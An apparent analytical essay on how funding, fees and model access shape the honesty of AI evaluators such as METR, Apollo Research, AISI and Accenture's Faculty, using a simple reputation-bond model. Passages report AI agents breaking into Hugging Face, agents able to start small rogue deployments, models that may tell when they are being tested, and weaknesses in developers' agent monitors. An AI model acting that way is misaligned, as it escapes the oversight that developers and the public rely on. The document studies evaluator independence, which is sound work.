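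AISI has since come through more political turnover. DSIT got a new secretary of state in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey, who gave AISI the extra £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* places the decision in the context of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act. AISI's budget grew because the danger looked greater, and it's hard to say how much its accuracy contributed.

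Both institutes have gained or lost mainly because of what their governments wanted. There is little evidence here that either government regularly rewards accurate findings or punishes inaccurate ones, though two countries over two years are a small sample and officials seldom explain such decisions in full.

Political risk also weakens the bond by making an institute's future worth less. Suppose the people running an institute value each further year of its existence equally, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the institute were certain to last forever, its future would be worth 20 times that yearly value today. If it had a 10 percent chance each year of closing for reasons unrelated to its work, its future would be worth 6 times the yearly value, and with a 30 percent chance, only 2 times. (With interest rate r and yearly closure risk q, the multiple is (1 − q)/(r + q).) The same reasoning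 applies to a director, who has little to lose from a finding being discredited next year if they expect to be gone by the summer.

CAISI may also be strongly tempted to shade its findings. A government that wants the world to adopt American AI would be pleased to hear that American models are safe and Chinese ones are full of vulnerabilities, and CAISI would gain immediately from pleasing the people who set its budget. Such a finding may well be true in a given case, and there is no public evidence that CAISI has shaded one this way.

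### Does a secure budget help?

In the argument so far, a secure budget is a weakness, because an institute that can't lose its money has less reason to be careful. The opposing view is that security makes an institute freer to report bad news, much as a long grant does for a nonprofit. In the honesty condition, a small V does no harm if G is even smaller.

AISI offers some support for this view. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable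 proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham read out parts of the letter at a committee hearing the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

This was unwelcome news for the industry, and it came from a body with planned funding until 2030. But it suited Burnham, who wants the G-20 countries to agree on AI safety in 2027. A harder test would be a damaging finding about a company whose help the government needs. The package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in AI model credits. If AISI reported that one of those companies' models was too dangerous to release, ministers would have a reason to regret the report.

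Secure funding can also make a body less responsive. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then proposed a date when members would be unavailable. The committee could criticize AISI in writing, but it doesn't set AISI's budget.

A multi-year budget with a real review at the end may be the best compromise. It protects an institute that annoys a minister in any one year, but the institute can still lose funding at the review if its work turns out to be poor. AISI's four-year plan is closer to this than CAISI's yearly appropriation, provided that whoever decides AISI's next budget considers the quality of its findings.

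### Public money for outside evaluators

METR holds a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. METR advises the office on its approach and on technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. It doesn't publish the contract's sum, length or renewal terms. METR reported no income from services on its 2024 tax return, so the payments probably began later.

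Losing this contract would not by itself endanger METR. But if a regulator with access to METR's methods decided those methods were unreliable, donors and developers would trust METR less.

The AI Office is also an unusual customer because a strict test serves its own interests. It may have to defend its decisions against developers with good lawyers, and a method that missed a serious risk or reported one that didn't exist would embarrass it. In that respect, it resembles the buyers in Klein and Leffler's model more than a developer does. But METR is helping the office with methods, and a flaw in a method may take longer to surface than a wrong finding about a particular AI model.

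AISI is both a partner of METR and a donor. It has the expertise to spot weak work and could withdraw its support if it found any. METR would also be affected if British politics changed AISI's priorities, but probably not by much, because METR raised $71 million in commitments in 2026.

Grants for individual projects are smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in total and up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). At the October 2026 exchange rate, the maximum grant was worth about $268,000, or 3 percent of what METR spent in 2024. That could be most of a project's budget for a university group, but an established evaluator could lose it and keep operating.

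## Developer fees and venture capital

Some evaluators sell their work to the developers whose models they test, and investors fund these evaluators hoping that sales will grow. A developer that pays for an evaluation has a direct interest in the result, unlike a donor or a government.

### When the tested company is the customer

In a typical paid evaluation, the developer chooses the evaluator, agrees on a scope and a price, and provides access to the model. The evaluator reports back, and a few months later the developer has another model to test and decides whether to hire the same evaluator.

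Evaluators that rely on developer fees want to be hired again. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this gives them a reason to be lenient, and compare the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top grade. Agencies gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages, which lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

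An obvious safeguard is to forbid fees that depend on the result. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work through the AI Evaluator Forum, covering such fees, access to models, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest). The forum began in December 2025 and aims to help evaluators agree on shared standards. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying an evaluator more for finding more failures.

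These rules help with a single contract, but they don't stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time. If an evaluator expects a favorable report to bring another $500,000 contract and a critical one to bring nothing, its income depends on the result even though each contract pays a flat fee.

A developer that chooses its evaluators and which reports to publish can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each evaluator has a 20 percent chance of missing it. The developer hires up to three evaluators in turn, stops when one of them finds nothing, and publishes only that report. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the developer has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a clean report. Evaluators' fear for their reputations doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require any of them to misreport a finding.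 There is no public evidence that any AI developer has done this, but the confidential contracts that would make it possible would also keep it from becoming public.

### A handful of buyers

The honesty condition can show how much it matters that evaluators of the most advanced models have so few possible customers. Suppose an evaluator has N customers of equal size, so that each accounts for V/N of its franchise value. If it reports an unwelcome truth, there is a chance d that the developer it tested will leave. By shading the finding it avoids that risk, which makes the temptation G equal to d × V/N. The condition p × L × V ≥ G then becomes

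p × L ≥ d/N

If all of an evaluator's contracts double in size, it has twice as much to lose from a discredited finding but also twice as much reason to please each customer, so the balance between the two stays the same. Growth makes the evaluator more honest only if it brings in new customers.

The table below assumes that an unwelcome finding has a 50 percent chance of driving the developer away and that a discredited finding destroys half of the evaluator's franchise value.

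| Equal-sized customers | Exposure probability needed to keep the evaluator honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

An accounting firm with a hundred similar clients has a financial reason to be honest even if almost nobody checks its work. An evaluator with four clients has that reason only if outsiders catch a quarter of its shaded findings, which is hard when much of the evidence is secret. If customers differ in size, the largest customer's share of V replaces 1/N. FAR.AI lets developers supply no more than 10 percent of its revenue, so even if all of that money came from one company, FAR.AI would be roughly in the ten-customer row.

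This calculation may overstate the loss for evaluators with few customers. A developer that received a softened finding has little reason to leave when the softening is exposed, so an evaluator with a single customer might lose almost nothing.

But developers can't replace evaluators as easily as the calculation assumes. Brundage and colleagues describe specialized AI auditing as a very young field in which organizations have different strengths. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, for example, while Transluce focuses on white-box evaluations, which examine what happens inside a model. A developer that dropped Apollo over a harsh report might struggle to find anyone else who could do the same work, and people might ask why it had dropped Apollo, both of which would make d smaller.

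### What the developer is buying

A developer may pay for an evaluation to learn something, such as whether its safeguards will stop an attacker. It will keep paying as long as the work is useful, whatever the public thinks of the evaluator. A developer may also pay to convince customers, regulators or the public that its model is safe, but the evaluator can help with that only if those people believe its findings.

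When a developer pays an evaluator only because the work is useful, the income does little to keep the evaluator honest in public. The evaluator might keep most of that income after a public scandal, so it adds little to what the evaluator would lose from a discredited finding. But the developer can still withdraw it after an unwelcome report, which adds to the temptation to soften findings. Income that depends on public trust increases both the potential loss and the temptation.

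An evaluator's reputation matters most when it reports finding no problems, which is also the result developers most want to publish. An evaluator that breaks through a model's safeguards can give the developer the attack to reproduce. But when it reports that it failed to break through, the developer has to trust that it was competent and tried hard.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research was initially funded by donations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records another of $2,178,700 in May 2024. At that time Apollo was still a project inside another charity.

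In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Apollo argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also argued that safety research and tools were so far behind what was needed that the response had to be much larger, and that a company could grow more easily. It expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape that market.

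Investors can buy shares in a public benefit corporation but not in a nonprofit. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares. Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others also invested. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted, but the announcement doesn't give the total.

Apollo's new money is for products. The first, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, which write and run software, and is meant to catch dangerous behavior before it causes an incident. Apollo is offering it first to the companies furthest ahead in building or using AI agents, and plans to adapt it later for a broader market. Donors still pay for part of Apollo's governance work and research.

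Apollo's donations depend directly on people believing its research. Sales of Watcher depend more on whether the tool works, which customers can partly check by planting bad behavior and seeing whether Watcher detects it. But many customers will probably try Watcher because they know Apollo's work on scheming, so a discredited finding would lose Apollo some sales. If Watcher attracts hundreds of customers outside the frontier developers, it could also make Apollo much less dependent on any one developer.

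But the product creates new temptations. A company that sells monitoring for AI agents gains when people think agents are dangerous. It also gains from staying on good terms with developers, whose models it tests and who are among the most likely buyers of its tools. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. These temptations conflict, but Apollo could give in to both by exaggerating the danger from agents in general while going easy on a particular customer's model. It has published norms on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that it has done either.

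Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized its approach to safety. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats either way, so the other directors could outvote them. Kokotajlo may still have more influence than his one vote gives him, because people would notice if he resigned in protest.

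Apollo's conversion from a nonprofit to a private company could have upset donors, who had paid for research that the company would now own. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might convert and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. It hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, then bought the property at that price. The remaining charitable funds are meant for work that fits the nonprofit's mission, such as building the field of evaluation.

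### Irregular and its investors

Irregular began in 2023 as an Israeli business called Pattern Labs. It tests how well AI models can carry out or resist cyberattacks. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, its tests range from getting past antivirus software to running whole attacks without human help. Irregular also develops defenses. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) reports that the company plans to spend the $80 million on defensive systems, testing infrastructure and security tools.

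Irregular (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. Calcalist reports that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $30 million in the first. The second raised about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and individual investors, including Assaf Rappaport, who runs the security company Wiz. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites an unnamed source close to the deal, who said the deal valued Irregular at $450 million.

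Irregular described its annual revenue only as "millions". If that means less than $10 million, investors valued the company at more than 45 times its revenue. They must have been paying mainly for the chance that AI security testing would become a much larger business and that Irregular would have a good share of it, rather than for its existing contracts.

Irregular named OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Much of what it sells them is useful even if the public does not trust Irregular, because a developer can repeat an attack and fix the weakness. Public trust matters more when a developer cites Irregular's tests in a system card as evidence that a model is safe to release. Trust may also matter to future customers, since a bank or government buying AI security would probably ask whether Irregular's earlier tests had proved accurate.

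Shares give a company's founders a personal financial stake in its reputation, which a nonprofit's founders lack. If a scandal halved Irregular's value, its founders and any employees with shares would be much poorer, at least on paper. In this respect, a startup is closer to Klein and Leffler's model than METR or AISI is.

But the price of a startup's shares mostly reflects hopes for growth, and growth depends on pleasing customers. Founders may also sell the company before anyone discovers that an old finding was wrong. Unless the sale contract lets the buyer recover money for old mistakes, the buyer then bears the loss and the founders escape Klein and Leffler's bond. Sequoia, which led the investment in Irregular, has also invested in OpenAI, so a finding that hurt OpenAI could reduce the value of that investment.

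### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest sums so far come from an agreement that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's. It will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company "expect[s] to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for such work.

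Anthropic and Accenture's planned $2 billion investment in AI model evaluation is for building capacity in general and isn't a contract. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called the money a commitment, but Anthropic said "expect", which leaves more room to change course. A longer version of the Reuters story, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), adds that both companies plan similar work with other evaluators and developers. So some of Anthropic's money may go to Accenture's competitors, and some of Accenture's may pay for work on other companies' models.

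*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Accenture also pays Anthropic, as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that the two companies created a business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Anthropic said then that the companies would also invest jointly in a center of expertise on Claude and let Accenture's corporate clients try Claude at Accenture's sites.

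Accenture is therefore evaluating a supplier whose product it helps to sell. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, some clients might delay projects that Accenture was going to run, and it could lose more from those delays than it earns in evaluation fees. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, so it could move some of those clients to OpenAI's product, but that would give it a different conflict of interest.

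Evaluation is a tiny part of Accenture's business. An investment of $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the roughly $70 billion in revenue that Accenture reported for its 2025 financial year. Losing Anthropic as a customer would barely affect Accenture, but this doesn't necessarily make it unusually independent, because L is small too. Most of its clients hire it for other things and would probably stay after a discredited evaluation.

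Suppose that Accenture's whole relationship with Anthropic makes up 1 percent of Accenture's franchise value, that a discredited evaluation would destroy 2 percent of the franchise value, and that an unwelcome finding has a 50 percent chance of ending the relationship. Accenture then has a financial incentive to stay honest only if the probability of exposure is at least 25 percent, the same threshold as for a specialist with four equal customers in the table above. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that size alone doesn't make a company independent.

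Faculty's position inside Accenture adds to the conflict. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026 (Accenture, 2026), in a deal that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* valued at about $1 billion. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer. He therefore runs the company that will evaluate Anthropic's models while helping to set the technology strategy of one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Accenture could reduce this conflict by having the evaluators report to someone with no role in buying or selling AI.

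Accenture also has a selfish reason to find real problems, because it relies on Claude for its own work and a serious failure at a client would embarrass it. But this gives it more reason to learn about a problem than to publish it, since it could tell Anthropic privately and protect its own clients without informing anyone else.

Reuters reports that Accenture's shares rose 7 percent after the agreement was announced. Fees for testing Anthropic's models are unlikely to explain the whole rise for a company of Accenture's size. Investors may have expected that closer ties with Anthropic would bring in more consulting work, or that Accenture would sell evaluations to many other companies.

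Anthropic wrote in its announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. According to Stanciuc, it also said that pooled or government money would be better than direct payment, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for acknowledging these weaknesses, but doing so doesn't change what Accenture stands to gain or lose. Anthropic also has an alternative to paying evaluators, because METR works inside the company and accepts no fee.

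### Epoch AI's paid work

Epoch AI publishes a list of its collaborations and consultations, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes four AI developers.

| Developer | Work by Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for its set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing an AI "co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
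| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. Its clients have also included the hedge fund Bridgewater, the EU's AI Office and METR, another evaluator.

Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, so it could probably survive losing all four developers as clients. Its grants depend on people believing what it publishes, while its consulting for investors depends more on whether they find the advice useful.

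OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns the questions and can see the text and solutions of all but 50, which Epoch holds back. OpenAI could use the questions to measure its own progress even if nobody else had heard of FrontierMath. But a high published score does little for its reputation unless people trust the benchmark, and one reason to doubt it is that OpenAI, unlike its rivals, can see most of these questions. The 50 hidden questions allow a partial check, since a model with an unfair advantage on the others should do noticeably worse on them.

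Good benchmarks are expensive, and Epoch approached several other potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which was willing to pay. Epoch now asks several questions before it accepts work, including whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It has also committed to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. That commitment addresses the slow disclosure that critics attacked in January 2025, but it doesn't stop a developer from owning part of a test that measures its models.

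### Whether developers should pay

One argument for paid evaluation is that it could bring in more money than donations. If Anthropic invests $200 million a year, that will be almost three times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in its record six months, and METR's money may have to last several years. Fees from developers would also make evaluators less dependent on a few donors and leave donations for work that no developer would buy, such as testing a model whose developer refuses to cooperate.

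A company may also find it easier to hire than a nonprofit, which can't offer shares. AI developers can offer their staff shares as well as high salaries, and Apollo and Irregular can offer shares too.

Speed matters because developers release models quickly. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded extremely short deadlines for outside testing. An evaluator with steady fees can keep people and equipment ready, whereas one that must raise a grant for each project may be unable to start before the release. Having them ready doesn't solve the problem if the developer allows only a few days for the test. A customer that wants quick answers may also prefer the evaluator that promises to finish sooner.

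Fairness is another argument for developer fees. Developers create the risks and earn the profits, so it seems reasonable that they should pay for the checks. Kalkar and colleagues accept this, but they object to a company both choosing and paying its own evaluator. They want to take the choice away from the developer, which could still pay for the evaluation.

The most worrying argument against the current system is that standards could fall even if every evaluator reports exactly what it believes. Suppose ten evaluators start out equally careful, but some are a little stricter than others in borderline cases. Developers hire the more lenient ones slightly more often. Those evaluators earn more, hire more people and gain more experience with the newest models. After a few years they may be better at the technical work, and their more lenient standards may have become normal.

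Reputation can't prevent this drift unless outsiders can see the findings and tell which evaluators are too mild. A paid contract, signed before either side knows the results, could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its main conclusions, including unfavorable ones. It could also require the developer to disclose every evaluator it hired for a model, which would make it harder to shop around for a clean report. Developers could still hire a milder evaluator next time, but outsiders would be more likely to notice.

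## Free model access, tokens and places inside the companies

METR doesn't accept money from AI developers, but it depends on them for access. An evaluator needs access to a model to test it before release, and needs to see how a company monitors its AI agents to judge whether the company would catch one misbehaving. This in-kind (non-monetary) support may be harder for an evaluator to replace than a grant, because only the developer can supply it.

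### What METR receives free

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR model access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a 2025 post that several developers gave it free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives.

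METR calls its free tokens "significant" but gives no quantity, so we can't reliably estimate their market value. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, suggests they are worth "many millions of dollars" but cites no usage figures. Even if that is right, METR could probably cope without free tokens, because anyone can buy tokens for public models and METR has the donations to pay for them.

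METR can't buy unreleased models or a company's internal records. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The report examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. An outsider with access only to public models could have done little more than guess at the answer. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures.

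METR wrote its reports on Chinese models without any company's help, so it could still publish reports if every developer stopped cooperating with it. But it would mostly be studying models already on the market.

### Conflicts of interest

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments. Gyges quotes one disclosure in which METR noted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared workspace that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues describe such ties as widespread among evaluators, and worry that people who share a network and a way of thinking about AI risk will overlook the same things.

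Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who knows that METR relies on Anthropic for access still can't tell whether a particular sentence would have been harsher if METR didn't rely on Anthropic.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks developers to pay fair market value for its work, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. Unlike open-ended free access, a contract at least puts a price on the support. But Apollo needs access as much as METR does, so its fees make it depend on developers for money as well as access.

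### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same.

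Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker, because a company can partner with an evaluator without letting it see much.

Apollo Research also wanted evaluators embedded inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our blog* argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the failure that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under Apollo's principles, an embedded evaluation should test specific claims about a model and end in a public report.

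Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic was also in early talks with evaluators other than METR, SecureBio and Accenture, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how a test can mislead, and to be independent. Independence means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. It's hard to see how an embedded evaluator could fully meet the last condition. METR relies on Anthropic for models, records and now desks, and Anthropic pays Accenture. On a looser reading, an evaluator must be able to survive without the developer. METR probably could, but a small firm with Anthropic as its only customer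 could not.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest yet of its kind and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

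### Who may publish and who may redact

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since 2025, but the terms still differ from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | Control over publication | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text first | Confidential details |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | METR needed no approval | Any non-public information about itself |
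| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | Non-public information |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports | Covered by the same review |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo will publish two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |

Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had cut from the GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic includes no veto.

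METR has also published opinions on the redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's objections. It found all five cuts reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

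METR's heavily redacted November 2026 report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic was a harder case. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's right to publish its conclusions was still worth having, because it let METR make a correction that no outsider could have made. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR worked out that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

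But outsiders can't easily check METR's corrections either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. When only six people outside the company can see the evidence, others can't easily repeat their work, and the exposure probability p in the honesty condition is low.

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal, and they may be the first to notice a problem.

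### The dispute over control

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that they wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. A week later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR.

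Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't apply to all of its work, because evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secrets from reports, not to approve them as a whole, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

The companies do have something to protect, since an embedded evaluator could take a valuable method to a rival, even by accident. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the speed of AI-assisted research at Anthropic matters both to competitors and to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

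Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. That may prevent some mistakes, but the firms have little reputation yet, and they would have to build one on reports that Anthropic had approved.

The companies also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. If that ban applied to whole organizations, each embedded evaluator would depend on a single developer, the worst position in the earlier calculation about equal-sized customers. METR signed an agreement with OpenAI while it had a team inside Anthropic, which suggests that the companies haven't imposed a ban that broad.

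### Access as a bond to the developer

Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic probably can remove its evaluators, because it made its commitment unilaterally and the White House accord is voluntary. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

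An evaluator forfeits a quality bond if its finding is bad, but it loses access if it displeases the developer. A true finding can displease the developer as easily as a false one.

The evaluator in the first section had a franchise worth $60 million and an expected loss of $3 million from shading a finding. Suppose a quarter of the franchise's value, $15 million, depends on access granted by one developer, and an unwelcome finding has a 20 percent chance of ending that access. Shading the finding then protects an expected $3 million, which equals the expected loss from shading. If the chance were 40 percent, the evaluator would have a clear incentive to shade, even if it had never accepted a fee.

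METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It let participants leave silently before they approved the release of their information. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

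A careful evaluator would leave out an indefensible claim anyway, so the important question is whether METR would also have left out an equally weak claim that flattered a company. The lack of comparisons between developers seems a more serious loss, because a government or a large customer would want to know which one was the riskiest. Companies could also withdraw without disclosure, so readers know which four finished but not whether a fifth started and dropped out. METR stands by its conclusions and presented the exercise as a pilot that wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

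Access can also change an evaluator's mind in ways that readers can't check. While METR was preparing its March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR dropped some objections and softened others because of information that Anthropic's report didn't contain. But when Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, METR became slightly more suspicious of the others.

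Developers may also welcome alarming findings. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that a frightening result can advertise how capable a model is, and that developers encourage such results through the access they grant and what they feature in system cards. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access might exaggerate what a model can do and judge the company's safeguards leniently.

### After an unwelcome finding

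There seems to be no documented case of a developer withdrawing or narrowing an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding.

METR has given developers several reasons to do so. In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it raised two major objections. Anthropic's alignment tests might not work on a model that can tell it is being tested, and Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's autonomy was a small survey of its own employees. METR's May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research was harsher. METR still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices the next month.

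OpenAI reacted in much the same way. On September 30, METR's president testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's chief executive also testified that day, warning that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. On October 22, METR reported new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI signed agreements with both organizations in November.

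This is good evidence that developers will tolerate public criticism, at least for now. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat an evaluator whose finding delayed a profitable release. Contracts are often confidential, so a developer could narrow an evaluator's access without outsiders noticing. And if evaluators soften the findings most likely to end their access, there will be little retaliation to observe.

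Developers have a selfish reason to keep working with evaluators who criticize them. Anthropic can't show the public all of its evidence, so it needs an outside evaluator the public will believe. A critical review from METR makes METR more useful to Anthropic, because its favorable conclusions then carry more weight. Dropping METR soon after such a review would waste that advantage and make people wonder what Anthropic was hiding.

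This protects an evaluator only if people find out that it has lost access. A developer that can withdraw silently loses almost nothing by doing so. If the evaluator has the right to announce that a developer has withdrawn or refused to share evidence, that right may deter the developer from doing either, so the evaluator may never need to use it.

### Evaluators that can walk away

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has said that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". He was replying to a reader who had said that evaluators have to choose between access and integrity.

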